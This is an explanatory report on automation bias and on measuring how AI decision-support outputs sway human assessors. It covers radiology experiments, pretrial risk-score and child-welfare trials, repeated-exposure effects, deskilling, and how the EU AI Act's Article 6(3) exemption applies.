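Exam software could fill in the predicted mark and ask for a written reason only when the examiner changes it. A tired examiner with 200 scripts left would probably accept more predictions than if she also had to write a reason for agreeing. Neither Rosbach and colleagues nor Taib and colleagues varied the effort of agreeing or disagreeing in their experiments, so their results don't measure how much it matters.

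AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Pesapane and colleagues made the AI's advice wrong in some cases and varied when radiologists saw it. When the advice came first, radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct first impression to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). If people mostly avoid the effort of changing an answer, giving one first should have protected the radiologists, but it made hardly any difference. Simply asking assessors to decide before they see the output may therefore do less than many organisations expect.

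Responsibility is harder to isolate because it depends on what happens to assessors who turn out to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Where the output is the default, accepting it looks like inaction. A benefit officer who overrules a fraud warning has visibly made her own decision, while a colleague who accepts a false warning has only followed the system. The default and the fear of blame then both encourage assessors to accept the output, and only an experiment that varies one at a time can separate their effects.

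One way to detect the effect of responsibility is to score a person's judgement separately from the action she chooses. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did this with radiology residents, scoring their BI-RADS category and their recommendation for the patient independently. A resident who categorises an image correctly but recommends the AI's wrong plan may be passing responsibility to the system, although she could also believe that its treatment advice is better than her own.

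### Advice that fits a stereotype

An assessor may also follow an output only when it matches what she already expects about a group. Laux and Ruschemeier cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who call this "selective adherence" in their work on public-sector decisions. It is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a benefit officer follows 60% of warnings about claimants from one district and 20% of those about claimants from another. If she gets equally many warnings about each, her overall switch rate is 40%, the same as a colleague who follows 40% of the warnings about each district. Her decisions would be unequal even if the system were equally accurate for both districts.

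To test for this, researchers have to keep the case and the advice the same and change only the patient. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* did this with 50 doctors. Each doctor watched a video of a patient with chest pain, randomly assigned to show either a white man or a Black woman. The doctor proposed a plan and then worked with a decision support system.

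Small experiments of this kind can miss important differences. With 25 doctors in each group and one yes-or-no decision per doctor, switch rates near 50% must differ by about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. Researchers also need to include both favourable and unfavourable advice, because an assessor who is quick to accept a warning about one group of people may be slow to accept reassurance about it.

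### Experience

The best-known experiment on wrong advice in mammography is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest the BI-RADS category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion |
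|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the team did not compare these results to readings done without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40. If their unaided accuracy was 40%, the help was twice as large as the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI rather than how they use a real product.

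More recent work also finds that experience protects people from some false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features that resemble aneurysms. In 30 readings involving these features, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

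The English screening readers were also experienced, but they missed many more cancers when the AI did not mark them. Expertise may help less with a missing mark than with a false one, because a false mark gives the reader a specific place to examine and reject. These groups were small and did different tasks, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of error directly enough to settle the point.

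### Explanations

A natural response to misleading advice is to show people why the system gave it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians used each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

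Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one.

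Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, and a clinician who noticed this could have rejected the prediction. But she would first have had to realise that the model was basing a diagnosis of the lungs on bone, and then that it was using bone density as a proxy for age, which the heat map did not show.

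Pesapane and colleagues found a much larger benefit from heat maps. According to AuntMinnieEurope, when wrong advice came first, radiologists followed it in 17.8% of cases with heat maps and 36.1% without. They revised correct first readings in 17.2% of cases with heat maps and 33.9% without. Heat maps reduced the odds of following wrong advice that came first by about 62% in the raw counts and 44% after statistical adjustment.

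The two experiments used different readers, tasks and errors, so they don't contradict each other. A highlighted spot that looks normal is probably easier to dismiss than a real but irrelevant feature such as low bone density. And if the model is right, a heat map may add little to the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

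### Ignoring good advice

People also follow good advice too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, although about 50% is reasonable when the adviser is independent and equally good. Some studies of algorithmic advice find more movement. In one, general practitioners judging cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate.

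How much accuracy is lost through this caution depends on the adviser. Suppose an examiner is typically wrong by 3 marks and the software by 1, and their errors are unrelated. If she moves 30% of the way towards each prediction, her typical error falls to about 2.1 marks. If she moves 90% of the way, it falls to about 0.9, slightly better than the software alone. An auditor who saw her follow the software that closely might suspect automation bias, although she would be making the best use of the information.

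Kahn and colleagues tried to measure overuse and underuse together. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. After giving a first answer, each person usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change the answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

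In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In five practice rounds they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that it protected the cadets.

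The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and concludes that algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of algorithms, was much more common than automation bias. The numbers do not support this. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice. The paper's percentages for the public are based on 1,592, so they must include nearly all of these rounds, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If half of the recommendations were right, the 718 "rejections" equal about 90% of the correct recommendations. The count almost certainly includes people who were right at first, received advice that agreed with them and had no reason to switch.

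The same denominator makes the rates of automation bias too low. For rounds with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues' model predicted that the cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Even these figures are lower than the switch rate defined above, because they include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and could not switch to it.

The source of the advice had little effect. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst. They responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that testing was still in progress. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but it also means that an organisation can change how often its assessors follow a system just by describing it as well tested.

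### When the assessor cannot check the output

None of these experiments used a pattern that researchers had first shown to be imperceptible to the assessors. The radiologists could look for a tumour, the pathologists could examine the cells that the AI had counted, and the clinicians with the biased model had a full description of the patient. The results therefore show how people treat advice that they can check at least in part. Switch rates may differ when people cannot check the advice at all.

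Kahn and colleagues' experiment contains the closest comparison. In the five harder rounds, they hid one of the three identifying features completely, so nobody could verify the recommendation from the picture. For that reason, they left these rounds out of their analysis of right and wrong advice. Comparing how often people followed wrong advice in the easy and hard rounds would have been informative but not conclusive, because the harder rounds always came last and differed in other ways. It is also easier to be cautious about a hidden feature than an imperceptible one, because people can see that something is missing.

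Photographs of the retina would make a better test. In Delavari and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's until they had a short training session. Researchers could train a random half of a new group, then show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong model outputs. If training reduced harmful switches without reducing helpful ones, the ability to check the cue would explain the difference. If both fell equally, training would only have made people more confident in themselves.

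An assessor who cannot check an output and has no useful information of her own does best to follow every output or none, depending on the system's record, though this may feel irresponsible. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the system is right 80% of the time. If she always follows it, she is also right 80% of the time. If she follows it in a random 80% of cases, to match its accuracy, she is right only 68% of the time. The 20 refusals in every 100 of her recorded cases could look like independent judgement, but on average 16 of them would be mistakes.

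## Measuring how far the output moves decisions in practice

To calculate a switch rate, researchers need to know what people decided before they saw the output, and systems in everyday use rarely record that. A benefit officer opens a file with the score already on the screen, and her final decision is the only trace of what she thought. To measure the output's influence, her agency has to estimate what she would have decided without it:

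influence = share of cases decided a certain way with the output − share of the same cases decided that way without it

Nobody can observe the same officers deciding the same files with and without the output at the same time. Every method therefore needs a substitute for the decisions made without the output, and some substitutes are much better than others.

### Override logs

Overrides, where the final decision differs from what the system proposed, are the easiest to count because many systems log them automatically.

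In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that the software calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. Counsellors could change a profile. Although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, they changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

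The log would show the same 0.58% whether the software had a large influence on decisions or almost none. If counsellors working alone would have chosen a different profile for 30% of people, the software changed about 29 decisions in every 100. If they would have chosen differently for only 1%, it changed fewer than one in 100.

A low override rate is just as poor a measure of accuracy. Two systems could each have an override rate of 1% over 1,000 cases, even if one made 10 errors and a careful reviewer corrected them all, while the other made 200 and a tired reviewer corrected only 10.

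There are reasons to suspect that counsellors in Poland accepted more than 99% of the profiles out of deference, not because they thought the profiles were good. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also had little time to form their own view. Interviews took 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or roughly 13 seconds per question if they asked all 24. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an official evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. The government later decided to scrap it.

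However, the log also does not show all of the counsellors' influence. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought the main problem was the lack of an address. A counsellor who has already chosen the answers that lead to a profile may have no need to override it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that counsellors still exercised a lot of judgement, but at a point the software did not record.

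Reviewers can reject correct outputs, so a high override rate isn't proof of good review. Override logs are more useful for deciding where to look further, for example when one office overrides ten times as often as another. The agency could then take a random sample of cases in which the office that overrides less accepted the output, and have someone decide them again without seeing it. If she disagreed with a quarter of the original decisions, that office's low override rate would look much more like deference, although the agency would still have to find out who was right.

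### Before and after

Decisions made before a system was introduced are a better substitute, since its output cannot have influenced them. But other things may have changed at the same time, such as the law, the staff or the cases.

American courts have used this method to judge the effect of pretrial risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will commit a new crime or fail to return to court if released. Many people expected the scores to reduce the number of people in jail sharply and permanently. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky found a much smaller decrease. They attribute such disappointing results largely to differences in how far judges followed the recommendations.

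A statewide average can hide differences in how judges respond to risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), which found that the racial gap in Kentucky grew after the scores were introduced. Judges followed the recommendations more often in counties with more white residents, and they overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

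It can also be unclear which part of a system affected decisions. In Kentucky, the recommendations attached to risk predictions changed while the predictions stayed the same, and this alone altered judges' decisions. A court that compares its decisions before and after adopting a risk score may actually be measuring the effect of the recommendations that come with it.

A comparison group can remove some of the other influences on the release rate. Suppose the rate rises from 60% to 64% in counties that adopt a score, and from 58% to 61% in similar counties that don't. Three of the four points would probably have happened anyway, which leaves an estimated effect of one point. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is easier to believe if they did for several years beforehand.

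A before-and-after comparison from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has clearer figures. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from the 19 months before the launch with those from the 17 months after, leaving out cases in which staff had no choice.

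The overall share of reports that staff investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But for families in the approval category, the share rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch. An auditor who looked only at the overall share would have concluded that the score had no influence. The timing of the jump makes a gradual change in the caseload an unlikely explanation. However, the score and the approval rule were introduced together, so the timing does not separate their effects.

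### Accidental errors in the scores

A software fault in Allegheny County allowed a more informative comparison. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so some displayed scores differed from what the model should have calculated, though most were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done when the displayed score was wrong.

If staff had followed the display blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the families shown in the approval category, compared with 57% of those shown there by mistake. Staff could read the original records and knew what the caller had said, so an assessor could find this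 kind of error by checking.

These figures show that staff used other information, but they don't measure how much the display influenced them. Measuring that requires comparing families with the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for families who really belonged in the approval category. Staff investigated these families about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

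Taken literally, this means that the displayed score made no difference for these families. That is hard to reconcile with the jump from 58% to 71% when the tool launched. Perhaps the new tool made staff pay more attention to every family's history, regardless of the score they saw. The fault may also have produced the largest errors for families with long records, whose risk was obvious from the file. The main weakness of the method is that database errors do not affect families at random.

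The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong. The investigators' findings give it some independent support. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. But nobody knows what they would have found in the families they did not investigate.

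De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff learned the job before the score existed. People who start work with a score on the screen may never learn to read the raw records as well as these staff did, so the county would need to repeat the analysis with newer staff.

### Random assignment in a court

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random the cases in which assessors see the output. The two groups of cases then differ only by chance, so the decisions in one group are a fair substitute for the missing decisions in the other.

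In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained risk scores for failure to appear, new crime and new violent crime, a recommendation, and the criminal history behind the scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. It counted how often the judge imposed a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment, and how often the judge demanded cash.

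| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Defendants who failed to appear | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| Defendants with a new crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

The difference in signature bonds is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points in either direction. The printout therefore had little influence on average, though an effect of a few points is still possible.

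Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the printout and 79% without it, while men received them in 72% with it and 74% without it. Imai and colleagues call the evidence for different effects on men and women only suggestive, and either change could be due to chance.

Random assignment also helps with the selective labels problem, which is that the court cannot observe how someone who had to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond. Because assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group than in the other, the judge must be demanding cash needlessly from fewer of them there.

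The preliminary counts allow a rough calculation. With the printout, 53.1% of defendants received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4% without it, so the printout reduced needless demands for cash by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. It also reduced the share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime, from 22.4% to 21.3%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the judge's mistake rate was just under 2 points lower with the printout, but the 95% interval runs from about 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher.

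*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) develops a full statistical method for such comparisons and applies it to the same trial. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them worse. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

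### Random assignment in child protection

A larger trial in Colorado found that an algorithm's output can have useful effects without making people follow it more often. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in a county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare services and did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard.

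The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. They may have looked at it in more cases without writing it down.

Children in households whose scores were visible to teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with access to the scores investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. By the usual measures of agreement, the algorithm would seem to have had little effect, because access did not change the overall share of families investigated or lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and suggest that the score saved workers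 the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed at home and on the new allegation.

The evidence for better health is promising but not overwhelming. The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an index of six kinds of hospital visit (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of maltreatment, because children have accidents in safe homes and many abused children never reach a hospital.

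The results by race are even less certain. Teams that could see the scores investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, a group they had previously investigated at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. Only about 4% of the children in the trial were recorded as Black, and Grimon and Mills urge caution. Gaps in harm between several groups also halved, but these changes were not statistically significant.

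They attribute part of the success to information that the teams had and the algorithm did not. A reviewer who must act on an imperceptible pattern may have no such extra information. The county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself, so they relied on simulations to conclude that people with the algorithm would outperform the algorithm alone.

The Dane County trial involved a single judge, as Grimon and Mills note, while the Colorado trial involved about 170 workers. The tools, decisions and places also differed, so the two trials do not show whether judges are generally harder to influence than social workers. They illustrate why a trial should record what happens to people afterwards as well as how often decisions match the tool's output.

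### A trial with 400 flagged decisions

An exam board or benefits agency can run a smaller trial of its own. For example, if software has flagged 400 completed decisions as probably wrong, the agency could send all of them to reviewers but show the flag in only 200 of the files, chosen at random.

| | Flag shown | Flag hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 200 | 200 | |
| Decisions changed | 60 (30%) | 16 (8%) | 44 |
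| Changes that were right | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| Changes that were wrong | 25 | 4 | 21 |

Showing the flag raised the share of changed decisions by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 15 to 29), which is strong evidence that it influenced reviewers. The 16 changes made without the flag show that reviewers would have changed some decisions anyway. Without that comparison group, the agency might credit all 60 changes made with the flag to the software.

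The agency asks experts to judge whether each change was an improvement, without telling them whether the reviewer saw a flag or which decision came first. The experts find that 35 of the 60 changes made with the flag were right, as were 12 of the 16 made without it. The flag therefore led to 44 more changes, 23 right and 21 wrong, for a net gain of two correct decisions in 200 files.

Even the small gain of 1 percentage point is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of about 9.5. An agency would need around 1,200 files in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that an output influences decisions but far too small to show whether it improves them.

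This way of counting works for decisions with two possible results, such as granting or refusing a claim. When the decision is a mark, a reviewer can replace one wrong mark with another, so the agency should measure how far each mark is from the experts' mark before and after the review.

If the flag responds to a pattern people can't perceive, the experts can't tell from the file whether the changed decisions were right. The agency then needs outside evidence, such as a later biopsy or a check of someone's income. Without it, the trial can measure only how much the flag changed decisions.

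Reviewers also have to know when the software is switched off, or they may assume that it has cleared any file without a flag. In Colorado, the workers knew that some scores would be unavailable at random. The agency should also include unflagged files in both groups, because a trial with only flagged decisions cannot detect errors of omission.

### Effects that change with use

If each reviewer sees flags on some files and not on others, differences between strict and lenient reviewers affect both groups of files equally. But a reviewer's experience with one file may affect how she handles the next. She may start ignoring flags after seeing 50 useless ones, or stop checking them after seeing 50 good ones.

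Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose separating four effects. Suppose, for example, that an agency measures its reviewers in the fourth week of a trial. Those who have never had flags decide 80% of cases correctly. The figure is 86% for those who first get flags that week, 83% for those who have had them every week, and 77% for those who had them for the first three weeks and then lost them.

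| Effect | Comparison in week four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First week with flags, compared with never | +6 points |
| Habituation | Flags every week, compared with first week | −3 points |
| Global | Flags every week, compared with never | +3 points |
| Skilling | Flags just removed, compared with never | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. It is the effect to estimate if the agency is deciding whether to give everyone flags permanently. But if the agency saw only the 3-point gain, it would not know that half of the original benefit had disappeared.

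The other two effects help in deciding what to do next. If flags do harm at first but help later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting reviewers practise with the flags before using them on real cases, or making the display easier to learn. If the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training, or showing flags only where reviewers are most likely to find them useful.

A fading benefit can mean that reviewers trust the flags too much or that they have begun to ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. The agency can also track the switch rates for correct and incorrect flags separately. Reviewers are relying on the software too much if they follow a growing share of incorrect flags, and are ignoring it if they follow a shrinking share of correct ones.

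Carry-over biases a trial that decides file by file whether to show the software's recommendation. Suppose a reviewer's decisions match the recommendation in 60% of cases when she works without seeing it. Her agreement rises to 70% when she first sees recommendations, and to 90% after long use on every file. In a trial that shows them on a random half of the files, she gets only half the exposure. If habit grows in proportion to exposure, her agreement on the files with recommendations will settle at about 80%. The trial will measure an effect of 20 points, although using the software on every file would have an effect of 30.

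The trial can also overstate the lasting effect. If the first exposure adds 20 points but long use on every file makes her ignore the software completely, the trial will show an effect of about 10 points when the lasting effect is zero. Both calculations assume that she decides the files without recommendations exactly as she did before. If using the software has changed how she works alone, the comparison group no longer shows how she would decide if she had never used it.

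The Wisconsin and Colorado trials could both have this problem, because the same judge in Wisconsin and the same social workers in Colorado handled cases with and without scores. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between the judge's cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi report that the test may have been too weak to detect it. The Colorado trial kept each household in the same group, so a second report could not switch a family to the other group, but workers could still apply what they had learned from visible scores to families whose scores were hidden. If they did, the true effect of the scores was probably larger than the trial found.

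### Trials that assign people instead of cases

The simplest remedy is to assign reviewers at random, so that some always see flags and others never do. This gives a good estimate of the global effect but cannot separate the other three effects. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend a design they call a stepped double wedge. Some reviewers always have flags, some never do, some gain them at different times, and some start with them and lose them at different times.

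A five-week trial of this kind would need ten schedules: flags throughout, no flags, flags starting in week two, three, four or five, and flags stopping in week two, three, four or five. In each week from the second onwards, the agency could compare reviewers who had just gained or lost their flags with those who had always or never had them. Because each comparison would fall within a single week, a difficult batch of files would affect all the groups.

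The double wedge makes the estimate less precise. If the agency divided 20 reviewers equally, each schedule would have two people, and only four of the 20 would count towards the estimate of the global effect in the last week. Wang and Baiocchi calculate an allocation that puts somewhat more people on the "always" and "never" schedules, but this does not remove the problem. They advise using only those two schedules if there are few reviewers. The double wedge makes more sense if there are many reviewers and a pilot or past experience suggests that behaviour will change with use.

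Their method also assumes that one reviewer's flags do not affect another reviewer's decisions. This assumption would fail in the Colorado county, where workers decide in teams whose members change from day to day. A county like this would have to assign whole offices, and few counties have enough of them. The method also assumes that nobody updates the algorithm during the trial. An agency whose software changes every few weeks would have to keep one version throughout, or it could not tell whether the reviewers or the software had changed.

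### Loss of skill

Reviewers' loss of skill matters most when the software fails, because organisations often rely on them to notice the failure and keep working without the software. If reviewers can no longer decide alone, this safeguard is weaker than it was when the software was introduced.

The best-known recent work on whether doctors lose skill after using AI concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors detect growths without AI after using it routinely. Wang and Baiocchi cite this study among the reasons for growing concern about loss of skill, but they consider the evidence early and think it is still unclear how to measure such a loss.

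If doctors had lost some of their skill, we would expect them to detect less without AI. But a study that only compares the periods before and after a clinic adopted AI has the same weakness as the comparisons of courts before and after risk scores. Staffing, equipment, workload or the mix of patients examined without AI may also have changed.

A change in the mix of patients can by itself lower doctors' detection rate without AI enough to look like a loss of skill. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, and its doctors find growths in 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 35% overall. The clinic then introduces AI and uses it for 70% of the high-risk patients and 30% of the low-risk ones. Of the patients still examined without AI, 70% are now low-risk, so the detection rate among them is 29%, even though the doctors are just as skilled.

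To measure loss of skill properly, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI. It would also have to compare doctors who had used AI with similar doctors who had not, during the same period. This comparison is becoming harder as fewer doctors work without AI. The skilling effect, as Wang and Baiocchi define it, covers only the moment when doctors lose access to the software. A doctor who does worse on her first day without AI may recover within a week, and the hospital has to keep measuring to find out.

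Reviewers who use software to detect patterns they cannot perceive can lose skill at finding the errors they can. An agency could check for this by planting ordinary, visible errors in files that reviewers read with the software switched off, then comparing experienced users with colleagues who had never used it. If the experienced users found fewer of the errors, the agency would have a reason to schedule regular work without the software's flags, even if the flags were still accurate.

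## Deciding whether the law treats the system as support

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether software is classed as high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. A system can therefore avoid the high-risk rules even if an agency knows from a trial that its deviation flag changes one decision in five. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a school or a benefits agency.

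High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must document their accuracy, make sure they keep records, and design them so that people can oversee them. A system that only supports an assessment can be exempt from these duties under Article 6(3). The most detailed explanation of the exemption is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission can still change. The Act does not apply to software that English exam boards use to mark exams in England, but it would apply to the same software at a school in Ireland or Germany.

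### The order of the test

A provider can classify a system by asking four questions in this order:

1. Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under certain EU product laws? If so, it is high-risk and the exemption is not available.
2. Does Annex III, a list at the end of the Act, include its intended use? If not, it is not high-risk.
3. Does it meet at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? If not, it is high-risk.
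4. Does it profile people? If so, it is high-risk even if it meets a condition.

Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, and the courts. One of the uses in education is evaluating learning outcomes, which the European Commission limits to summative assessment, the kind that counts towards a grade or qualification. Software that only comments on a pupil's practice essays is therefore not high-risk. It falls under Annex III if the teacher is also meant to use its reports to decide the pupil's final grade.

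Annex III covers a system even if a person always takes the final decision. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, so a provider cannot avoid that status just by requiring a human to approve the output. The human's role matters only under Article 6(3), where it can help to show that the software's own task is small enough. The four conditions cover systems meant to:

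- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- (b) improve the result of a completed human activity, such as the wording of a finished report
- (c) detect decision patterns or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is proper human review
- (d) prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

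A system is exempt if it meets any one of the conditions, and the provider does not have to prove separately that it is harmless. But the European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, based on the general rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. For example, a supplier might sell schools a detector of grading deviations and a separate tool that suggests marks, with both displaying their results on the same screen. If their combined output materially influences a student's grade, the European Commission would classify them as one high-risk system, even if the detector alone would be exempt.

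### What point (c) allows

Point (c) is the most permissive of the four conditions. It lets the software compare a finished assessment with earlier ones and lets a reviewer use the comparison to change the result. The European Commission gives software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work as an example of point (b), which sounds much like the Insight program for American disability decisions. But the Commission adds that improvements under (b) must not change anyone's rights or economic position, so a flag that helped turn a refused benefit into an award would be hard to fit there.

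Point (c) applies only after the assessor has taken all the steps her assessment requires. It could cover a system that checks marks an examiner has already submitted, but not one that alerts a judge who is still drafting a judgment, as happens in some Chinese courts. However, the European Commission gives an example of software that looks for deviations before a company has finished recruiting, and says that this use could fall under (c). Perhaps the Commission regards each interviewer's rating as a finished assessment, but a provider would be taking a risk by relying on that.

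The software is also limited to comparing decisions. According to the European Commission, it must not infer criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. The usual way of detecting deviations may conflict with this rule, because it trains a model to predict decisions from the features of each case. The provider can argue that the model uses its prediction only to measure a difference. However, the Commission also expects the software to tell the reviewer about the discrepancy, because a flag alone would not allow a proper review. If the software tells the reviewer that a mark of 14 is 3 marks lower than usual for such an answer, it has effectively proposed 17.

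A more cautious design would show her several earlier answers of the same kind with the marks they received, so that she could judge for herself whether the comparison is fair. The software would still influence her by choosing which answers she sees, and the Commission has not explained how to distinguish information from a proposal.

Finally, the human review must be what the European Commission calls "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the software's output together with the material behind the original assessment, so she cannot approve a change based on the flag alone. But if she cannot perceive the pattern that triggered the flag, she has no way to check the flag, even by rereading the entire file. The draft has no separate rule for this situation.

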